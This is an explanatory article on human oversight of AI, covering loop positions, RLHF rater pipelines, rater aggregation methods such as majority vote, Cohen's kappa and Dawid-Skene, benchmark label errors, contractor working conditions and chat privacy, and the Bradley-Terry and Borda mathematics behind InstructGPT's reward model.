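# Human oversight of AI at scale: who takes part, how their judgements are weighted, and how it has failed

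## What human oversight is and the choices every scheme makes

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch an AI system and can step in to reduce the harm it does. Radiologists do this when they correct a report that software drafted, and air traffic controllers do it when they override a suggested flight path. Many organisations treat human oversight as their last safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

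People also use the term more loosely, to include work done before a system has any users. For example, chatbot developers pay raters to say which of two answers is better, then train the model on their choices. On a strict reading this is not oversight, because the raters are not watching a system in use. But their judgements shape how the system treats everyone who uses it later, and the work raises the same questions about who the raters are, what happens when they disagree, and whether anyone has to act on what they say.

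The fuller definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Under this definition, oversight is deliberate, and an organisation assigns particular people to it and trains them. They monitor the system by comparing its behaviour with a benchmark, such as an error threshold or a legal standard. They also intervene by correcting an output, halting the system, escalating a case or retraining the model. Oversight, on this account, is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

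An organisation can appoint an overseer, supply a dashboard and still fail that test. The relevant information has to reach the overseer, who has to notice it and read it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some useful action must still be possible in the time left. Gaube and colleagues warn that if any of these conditions is not met, oversight becomes symbolic, and the overseer may take the blame for harm they had no means of preventing. A test based on results is also difficult because nobody observes the harm that did not happen. How to evaluate oversight remains an open problem.

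### Approving, watching and reviewing

Practitioners usually describe the overseer's position relative to a "loop". Someone in the loop approves each decision. Someone on the loop watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong, and someone over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate results.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person "in the loop" from one "on the loop" by what happens if the person does nothing, rather than by where they sit in the process. No decision comes out without the contribution of a person in the loop, while a 

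decision goes ahead unless a person on the loop acts. They illustrate this with two levels that are only one step apart on an older scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. If the human is absent, the level-five system stops and the level-six system carries on.

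One car can combine several arrangements. It might change lanes only if the driver confirms (a gate), and reroute around traffic unless the driver objects (a switch). Its emergency brake works too fast for any driver to correct, but someone can adjust the brake's sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count setting such limits in advance as a further form of control.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the drawbacks of each position. Approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and under a heavy caseload reviewers start to rubber-stamp. Watching for exceptions is faster but depends on reviewers staying alert, and their attention fades. Aggregate review can handle almost any volume, but the reviewer learns of harm to an individual late. The book recommends combining the positions according to the stakes, with individual approval kept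 for decisions that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people.

Baum and Laux go further and argue that a person who clicks "approve" on every case without real judgement is not an overseer at all. This is partly a matter of definition, since they reserve "overseer" for the corrective role. They allow that one person can both run a process and check it, though they expect the checking to suffer. Even under a broader definition, a mandatory signature proves only that a human was present.

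Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers according to who in an organisation does it. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at patterns over days or weeks and changes the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations.

In their hiring example, applicants record video interviews, and software transcribes the answers and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor audio causes transcription errors, and more of them when the applicant's first language is not English. These errors can lower the score. In the real-time layer, a hiring manager sees a warning about audio quality and error rates and can ignore the score for that applicant. In the systemic layer, a technician tracks scores across groups of applicants and can switch the scoring off. Compliance officers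 judge whether a reported pattern amounts to unfair treatment, and they can also stop the software.

None of these people could do the whole job. The manager sees applicants one at a time and would struggle to notice that a whole group's scores had fallen. The technician would notice, but perhaps after the company had turned some of those applicants away. But splitting the work creates its own risk. When the researchers wrote out the roles for this case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other.

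### Where people enter a system's life

"Human in the loop" can describe both a weapons officer and someone labelling photographs, partly because the phrase comes from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where the human's responses become training data.

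People take part in overseeing an AI system at several stages. First, people label data, for example by marking a comment as abusive or a scan as abnormal. Later, raters compare the outputs of a partly trained model. Before release, testers try to make the model misbehave. After release, users react to what it produces, and if an organisation uses it to make decisions about people, staff may review those decisions.

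Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, shows several of these stages in one product. Anthropic says in the system card, the model's safety report, that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic ran most evaluations itself, but outside testers also assessed the model. For biological and chemical risks, the company used only automated assessments, without expert testers, because it judged Opus 5 no more capable in this area than its existing Claude Mythos 5. After release, users' chats may also go into training if they report feedback on them, for example with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise allow it, according to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

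The comparing stage needs a closer look, because it turns a modest number of human judgements into the behaviour of a whole system. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

1. Raters compare or rank several outputs of the model by some criterion, such as which is less harmful.
2. If several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their judgements into one result.
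3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on those results, so that it can score any output, including ones no rater has seen.
4. The developer adjusts the original model so that it more often produces outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out. The third step allows the method to scale, because the reward model then stands in for the raters. Any quirk in their judgements can therefore spread to answers that none of them read. Liu and colleagues also cover newer methods that partly replace the raters, either by having another AI system compare answers or by rewarding answers that a computer can check. People then contribute earlier in the process, for example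 by writing the principles that the AI judge applies.

### Who takes part, how their judgements count, and what power they have

Anyone who sets up an oversight scheme makes three choices, openly or by default: who takes part (specialists, hired crowd workers, a sample of the public, or any user who gives feedback), how to weight their judgements when they differ, and what effect the result can have. A compliance officer in the hiring example can shut the software down, whereas a user's thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer may enter a training set, where the developer decides what happens to it.

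Majority vote is the simplest way to combine judgements. If two of three raters call a chatbot's answer harmful, the answer is labelled "harmful". Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, supports this rule. If each rater is right more often than wrong, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. If each rater is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 78 percent of the time and a majority of five about 84 percent.

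Both conditions matter. If the raters are each right only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of three is right only about 35 percent of the time, which is worse than a single rater. If a confusing instruction misleads all the raters in the same way, adding more raters does not help.

A majority label also hides how close the vote was, so a vote of six to five looks the same as one of eleven to nothing. If ten raters judge an answer that insults a minority, and the two who belong to that minority call it harmful while the other eight call it safe, the training data records "safe". The alternative is to record that 20 percent of raters found the answer harmful.

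Before combining judgements, developers often check how far the raters agree. The raw percentage misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Take two raters who each mark 90 of 100 items as safe and who agree on 88 of them:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Rater A: harmful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

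Agreement of 88 percent is only 6 points above chance if both raters mark 90 percent of items safe. Two people who did so at random, without reading the items, would both say "safe" 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "harmful" 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, the standard correction for two raters, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

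The table shows why the figure is so low. At least one rater flagged 16 items as harmful, but both flagged only four of those. Nearly all their agreement was on safe items, although the purpose of the exercise was to identify harmful ones. However, kappa also depends on the mix of items. If both raters had marked half the items safe, the same 88 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

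### What the raters are for

Whether a kappa of 0.33 is a problem depends on why the developer asked raters for their judgements. Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater can have, and the question "is this answer harmful?" means something different in each.

In the role he calls extension, raters stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case. Raters are in effect asked, "Would the company call this harmful?" The developer should pick people who are good at predicting the company's view, test them on cases the designers have already labelled, and drop those whose answers differ too much. Disagreement among raters is noise, which a majority vote can remove. If the designers think the raters got a case wrong, they can overrule them.

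Raters can instead supply evidence that the developer doesn't already have. If an answer gives a medication dose, whether it is harmful is largely a matter of fact, and the developer should look for raters with medical knowledge. Agreement among them is then a reasonable sign that they are right, and Condorcet's argument supports a majority vote. If the developer wants to know what a community regards as harmful, the ratings work more like an opinion poll. The developer needs a representative sample and should keep the percentages, not just the majority answer. A low kappa may then accurately reflect a divided public, and removing the dissenters would falsify the result.

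In the last role, authority, raters decide what the system may produce, and their decision binds the developer even when the developer disagrees. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. He thinks no single crowd worker has this authority, but a group might if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents to be bound. Screening them for agreement with the company would defeat the purpose. Majority rule is the obvious way for them to settle disputes, but here its justification is fairness rather than accuracy, and giving minorities extra weight would have to be justified on the same basis.

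Evidence and authority can go together, as when people accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because of how the court selects them. Extension is incompatible with authority, because raters whom a company picks and corrects to match its own views are not independent of it. Coyne worries most about companies that blur extension and authority in public. A developer might advertise that outside people decided what counts as harmful while keeping the power to choose and overrule them, and so appear to hand over responsibility that it has kept.

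Coyne proposes putting different questions to different people instead of asking one pool of raters about everything. He would leave a chatbot's tone mostly to its designers, send dosage questions to people with the relevant knowledge, consult the community on offensiveness, and let a representative group decide whether the system should take sides in a political controversy. When the separate scores conflict, as when the more helpful answer is also the more offensive one, someone has to decide how much each counts. Coyne replies that this question too can go to designers, experts or representatives. That is true, but somebody still has to choose which of them answers it.

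## Hired labelling crowds, from Mechanical Turk to OpenAI's contractors

Developers usually hire strangers to make these judgements. Mechanical Turk, a website Amazon opened in 2005, set the pattern. A researcher posts thousands of small jobs there, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a tiger, often for a few cents each. Anonymous workers choose which jobs to do, and the researcher can refuse to pay for answers that look careless. The team behind ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image-recognition systems, had Mechanical Turk workers check that each picture matched its label.

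Nobody interviews these workers, so the researcher has to build checks into the work. The usual check is to give the same item to several people, often three or five, and combine their answers. Many researchers also hide test questions with known answers among the real ones and drop workers who miss too many. On larger projects, some workers review what others have done. All these checks cost money, since five answers per item cost five times as much as one, and someone who knows the right answers has to write the test questions.

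### From piecework to hired experts

Developers now want judgements that take more expertise than recognising a tiger, such as whether a legal argument holds up or a program has a subtle bug. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, DataAnnotation, Micro1 and Outlier (a Scale AI business) among the recruitment firms that supply coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Some of the work pays $150 an hour or more.

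Low-paid data work still exists. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of American data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour.

Better-paid labellers do not always have more discretion. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, revealed that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the replies. They work from a rule book. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), they check whether a reply answers the prompt, and they look for flattery, condescension, emojis and stock AI phrasing. The rules allow ChatGPT to write that it found some information, but not to write "as a chef, I like to...". The work reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, but one reviewer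 called it "very rote" and complained that the rules kept changing and often clashed.

In Coyne's terms, these contractors are an extension of the designers, and their job is to apply OpenAI's view of a good reply. This makes the complaint about clashing rules serious, because when two instructions conflict, careful raters can follow different ones and disagree, and hiring better raters will not fix that.

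### Weighing workers by how often they are wrong

A majority vote gives careful and careless workers equal weight. The classic alternative comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patients' records that may contain errors, even when nobody has the true answers.

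The method gives every worker a table of error rates. In the notation that Toloka, a labelling platform, uses for its own version, the entry e[k, c] is the probability that the worker answers k when the true answer is c. A table holds more than a single accuracy figure. It can separate a worker who misses half of all abusive comments from one who flags harmless comments as abusive. The calculation then runs as follows:

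1. Take the majority answer to each item as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each worker's answers with the provisional truth, and fill in that worker's error table. Also estimate how common each true answer is.
3. For each item, work out how probable each possible answer is, given what the workers said and how often each of them errs.
4. Use those probabilities as the new provisional truth, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

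Step 3 reweights the replies. Suppose that yes and no start out equally likely. Two workers who are right 60 percent of the time say yes, and one who is right 95 percent of the time says no. If the true answer is yes, the chance of getting these three replies is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018. If the true answer is no, it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. The probability of yes is therefore 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.152), or about 11 percent, although a majority vote would have recorded yes.

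It is less obvious how anyone could learn those accuracies without an answer key. The information is in the pattern of agreement. Call the accurate worker A and the other two B and C, and let them answer 100 questions, half of which have the true answer yes. If they make their mistakes independently, then on average all three will agree on 35 questions, A will be the odd one out on 17, and B and C will each be the odd one out on 24. Someone who sees only those counts can recover the accuracies. (To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that each worker is equally accurate on both kinds of question. The full method does not.)

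| Stage | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and of C | Chance that B and C are right when A disagrees with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote taken as true | 83% | 76% | 100% |
| After one round | 80% | 70% | 67% |
| After two rounds | 79% | 67% | 57% |
| When the numbers settle | 95% | 60% | 11% |

B and C agree with each other on only 52 of the 100 questions, barely more than the 50 expected by chance. Each of them agrees with A on 59. If the three err independently, the best explanation is that A is usually right and the others are often guessing. The procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", takes many rounds to reach this answer, and its estimate of A's accuracy falls at first.

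The method can also produce wrong estimates with high confidence. Suppose B and C both paste in answers from the same chatbot, which is right 60 percent of the time. Each is as accurate as before, but they now agree with each other on all 100 questions, while A agrees with them on 59. The method immediately settles on an estimated accuracy of 100 percent for B and C and 59 percent for A. It therefore rates the most accurate worker as the worst, and the final labels are right only 60 percent of the time. Any other shared mistake can have the same effect, because the method estimates accuracy only from agreement.

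Hidden test questions help here, since B and C would get only about 60 percent of them right. The method also needs most workers to do better than chance, and each worker to answer enough items to produce a meaningful error rate. It assumes that every item has a true answer. If the question is whether a joke is offensive, a worker with unusual but sincere views gets a high "error rate" and little weight.

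### Errors in the answer key

Developers use labelled data to score finished models as well as to train them, and a wrong label in a test set causes a correct answer to be scored as wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known collections of images, text and audio for such labels. They used a statistical method to flag items where a trained model's prediction conflicted with the label. Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged item (or, for the two largest collections, at each item in a random sample) and said whether they saw the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five backed the original label, the researchers counted it as an error.

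The workers confirmed about half of the flagged items, which put the average error rate at 3.3 percent. This is a minimum, because nobody rechecked the items the software had not flagged. The rates ranged from 0.15 percent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10 percent for QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches. Some datasets were labelled by automatic processes, so hired workers did not cause all of the errors.

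In ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images. For 1,428 of those, a majority of the five workers judging each image chose the label the model suggested. The other 1,488, about half, had no such simple correction. A majority saw both the original label's subject and the suggested one in 597 images and neither in 293, while the workers reached no majority on the remaining 598.

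The label errors did not change the ranking of the models that Northcutt and colleagues compared. But larger models had learned more of the systematic mistakes, so they did worse than smaller ones on the items whose labels the workers had corrected. The researchers calculated that if the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet rose by 6 percent, the small ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A company with messier data could therefore pick the wrong model without knowing it.

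Replacing the crowd with specialists has not solved the problem. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physics faculty and graduate researchers examined answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. In the three benchmarks that drew their questions from existing exercises and exams, the experts blamed the benchmark or its automatic grader in 148 of 152 cases and the model in four. Some of the faults were trivial. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

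The other three benchmarks consist of questions that experts wrote for the purpose. One is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The audit kept 116 of the 202 physics questions, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47 percent on the full set to 79 percent on the questions that remained. For four of the six benchmarks, the experts who did the audit looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had got wrong on every attempt. This is an efficient way to find bad questions, but it misses any whose wrong answer key the model happened to match. It also means that the 148 out of 152 is not an error rate for the benchmarks as a whole.

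*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports another check of the same exam, which did not select questions by whether a model had missed them. Of 99 physics questions, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, depended on the maximum number of load cycles, which the answer key assumed was ten million, although one million is an equally standard choice. The error rate may be higher in chemistry and biology. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised edition of the exam, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30 percent of the answers in those subjects are likely wrong.

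Some developers now use AI models to do the checking. For *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic-centred language model, three models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed every question that at least one strong model had missed. The audit removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3 percent, and the rate reached 18 percent on a medical benchmark. The most common fault was a wrong answer key. This is far cheaper than hiring professors, but the three models have learned from much the same text, so their agreement, like that of B and C in the example above, is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who worked independently.

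### Workers who pass the job to a chatbot

Crowd workers soon began using chatbots to do their tasks. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They logged keystrokes to see who had pasted text in, and ran a classifier designed to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. The study was small, and summarising is a task that chatbots do well and people find tedious, so the figure may not apply to quicker jobs such as choosing the better of two replies.

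Three years later, the firms that hire contractors ban the use of AI to do the work, but contractors use it anyway. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. According to one document, some projects had more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". Another admitted having used it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The accounts are anonymous and don't show how common the practice is.

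According to the documents, OpenAI's projects enforce the ban on using AI by having some contractors review the work of others. The reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation, and they may not use AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable. They look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work, and are instructed to judge the overall pattern. They must not tell a colleague why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier to hide.

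Plenty of people write quickly or like dashes without using a language model, but the secrecy prevents contractors from answering such evidence. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and removes an expert immediately once it has confirmed a case.

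A contractor's use of AI can get past the older checks too. A good chatbot will pass many hidden test questions, and two contractors who paste from the same chatbot will agree with each other. The developer also pays for a human judgement and gets a machine's, which it could have had for almost nothing. Some researchers worry about "model collapse", in which models that train on machine-written text get steadily worse, but the reports about contractors do not show that this has happened to OpenAI's models, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) points out.

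Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies and did not say which. They felt guilty about the work, so they sabotaged it by choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. They doubted the sabotage made much difference, given the hundreds of other raters.

They were probably right, at least for one person. But the two tactics are not equally harmful. If several people rate the same pair of answers, the Dawid-Skene method can identify a rater who always chooses the worse one and reverse that rater's choices. A random rater contributes nothing and ends up with a weight near zero. It is harder to correct for a rater who is honest only on some days, or to catch sabotage in a project that saves money by getting only one opinion on each pair. A large group of saboteurs acting together would be harder still, for the same reason as the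 shared chatbot.

### Pay, time limits and the state of the rater

The dismissed contractor told Cox that they used AI because they "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Working conditions may explain some of the poor labelling that firms treat as individual misconduct. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. Of those surveyed, 87 percent said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Many jobs come with an estimated completion time, and more than half of the workers given one felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

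The median worker had 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour, or $22,620 over a full year. But two-thirds of the workers also spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks to appear, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid for that time. For someone on the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours a week lower the real rate to about $11.75 an hour. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and 23 percent had health insurance through their employer.

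AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that these conditions lead to riskier AI systems. The survey supports this only indirectly, because it recorded what workers said about their own accuracy and did not compare their labels with correct ones. Both organisations also campaign for better conditions. Still, workers with too little time and training will find it hard to do the job well, and using a chatbot is one of the quickest ways to finish it.

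Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest a subtler way that raters' conditions could affect the data. They start from the standard model of a comparison, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' scores. They then let the scores depend on the rater's state at the time, such as stress or fatigue. The training data then reflects an average over the states the raters were in.

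If raters' moods vary at random around a steady judgement, the effects cancel out as labels accumulate, but they do not cancel if many raters spend long periods under the same strain. For example, rested raters might split evenly between a soothing answer and a blunter one, while exhausted raters choose the soothing one 70 percent of the time. If exhausted raters supply 40 percent of the labels, the soothing answer wins 58 percent of comparisons (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70). Collecting more labels from the same workforce would not change that figure, and the developer would train the model towards what tired people prefer.

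Correlated mistakes also make a big crowd less informative than it looks. By a standard formula, n raters whose errors are correlated at ρ carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred raters are worth about nine independent ones. Checks on agreement won't reveal this, since raters who are worn down in the same way may agree very well.

So far this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have set out predictions and a plan for testing them, but have no measurements yet. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, some of whom have sued over the harm the work did them. There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Anyone outside the companies would struggle to test the idea on real training data, because the available datasets rarely show how long a rater had been working or what they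 had read beforehand. A developer could start to test it fairly easily by giving some raters the same comparisons at the beginning and end of a shift.

### The people whose chats the raters read

ChatGPT's users also have little say in Project Lily. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. A summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user sometimes appears above the conversation. It can show what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live, according to Constantin's (2026) article for The Next Web, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

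404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication, but later pointed to a help page. OpenAI's help page on consumer data now lists four reasons why authorised staff and outside service providers may look at users' content: investigating abuse or security incidents, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving the models. Users can opt out of the last. On the same page, OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed.

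If a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, the whole conversation may still be used for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, and it excludes business customers' data unless they choose to share it.

Anyone who looks can find this information, but a contractor who works with the chats told Cox that users would not imagine someone was reading their conversations. Other companies make it clearer or ask first. Constantin notes that Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats, and that Anthropic uses human review for users who have turned the setting on.

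European law may require more than a help page. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient cannot identify them. On Constantin's reading, OpenAI must therefore tell users about its contractors even if it removes names from chats before the contractors see them. In the United States, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of misleading people about how private their conversations are. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

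## InstructGPT: how paid raters' comparisons become one reward score

OpenAI was already training models on contractors' judgements before ChatGPT existed. Early in 2022 it described InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to carry out users' requests, whereas the original simply continued whatever text it received. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to some prompts and ranked the system's answers to others, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

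The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time when the two models were the same size. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

### Choosing and instructing the contractors

OpenAI found its contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI, and screened them in four ways. The researchers marked a set of prompts and answers for sensitive content and checked how often each candidate agreed with them. They did the same with rankings of answers by quality. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. This question partly made up for OpenAI being legally unable to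 hire by demographic group. The researchers looked for roughly 75 percent agreement and a grade of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

In Coyne's terms, most of this selects for extension, since it favours people who judge as the researchers would. OpenAI also wanted contractors sensitive to the preferences of different groups. These two aims can conflict, because a candidate who noticed something offensive that the researchers had missed would have lost marks.

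Contractors worked from written instructions and could ask about hard cases in a shared chat room. The researchers revised the instructions as they went. At first they asked contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because contractors had to guess how someone might use the answer. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class. While producing training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but the researchers reversed that order for the final evaluation.

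At least one instruction to the contractors probably had an unwanted effect. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is because they told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned to score it highly.

Two contractors who judged the same pair of answers agreed 73 percent of the time. A separate group, whom OpenAI hired from the same firms without screening, agreed with each other 77 percent of the time, so there is no sign that screening made contractors more consistent. The researchers were not much more consistent in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Their agreement with each other ranged from about 65 percent on the hardest comparisons to 80 percent on the easiest. It reached about 95 percent on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests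 that much of the disagreement about summaries came from things one person had missed or read differently.

The summary project also tested majority voting among three raters, which increased agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Condorcet's theorem would predict 81 percent if the raters erred independently and the researchers were always right, but neither condition was likely to hold. For InstructGPT, OpenAI saved money by having a single contractor label most comparisons.

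Ouyang and colleagues report that of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and three-quarters were under 35. More than 96 percent of the data was in English. Other people's preferences counted too. The researchers wrote the instructions, and OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts for the ranking stage. Those customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The researchers say they are not claiming that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

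The InstructGPT researchers checked whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular contractors. They split the contractors into five groups, trained the model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth. It predicted the choices of contractors it had trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6 percent of the time. The drop was small, but everyone in the test came from the same narrow pool. Later projects recruited raters to represent a population.

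### From rankings to scores

For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so 33,000 prompts produced several hundred thousand comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects comparisons to scores. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

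1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. The chance is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if A is one point ahead, and 88 percent if A is two points ahead. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

OpenAI built its reward model from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that produces a single number. Training then works as follows:

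1. The reward model scores both answers in a comparison.
2. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into a probability that the rater would make the choice they actually made.
3. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the reward model put the rater's choice one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31. If it put that choice one point behind, the penalty is 1.31.
4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats the process with more comparisons.

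Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 60 choose A. The penalty is smallest when the formula gives 60 percent, which means A's score is 0.41 higher than B's. The result is the same whether all 100 raters found the choice close and leaned slightly towards A, or 60 were certain of A and 40 were certain of B. As Liu and colleagues point out, the standard model assumes that all raters share one underlying set of preferences, and it treats disagreement as noise.

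The final training stage can magnify a small difference in scores. Developers reward the chatbot for high-scoring answers but penalise it for drifting too far from its starting point. In the ideal result, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), each answer's new probability is proportional to its old one multiplied by e^(k × score), where k is larger when the drift penalty is weaker. If A and B start out equally likely and A's score is 0.41 higher, the chatbot gives A 60 percent of the time at k = 1. At k = 10 it gives A 98 percent of the time, even though 40 percent of raters preferred B.

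Developers have changed much of this process since 2022. They have brought in AI judges and automatic checks, and in direct preference optimisation (DPO) they train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses a written list of principles to guide the comparisons. But whenever a developer reduces conflicting judgements or principles to one score, some rule has to settle the conflict.

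### The voting rule inside the reward model

That rule dates to the 1780s, when Jean-Charles de Borda published a voting method that, in effect, ranks each candidate by its average win rate against the others. If a reward model is free to give each answer any score, and has enough comparisons, Bradley-Terry training ranks the answers in the same order as Borda's method. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments, and credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) with restating the result for RLHF.

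Borda's order can differ from what the majority wants. Take three answers, with 60 percent of raters ranking them A, B, C and 40 percent ranking them B, C, A. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C:

| | Share of raters | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 60% | 42% |
| Prefer A to C | 60% | 78% |
| Prefer B to C | 100% | 82% |
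| Average win rate of A | 60% | 60% |
| Average win rate of B | 70% | 70% |
| Average win rate of C | 20% | 20% |

A beats each rival 60 to 40, but B gets the highest score because it beats C every time. The reward model predicts each answer's average win rate correctly, even though its prediction for every pair is wrong. In the proof, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its real one when the penalty is as low as possible, and an answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted average.

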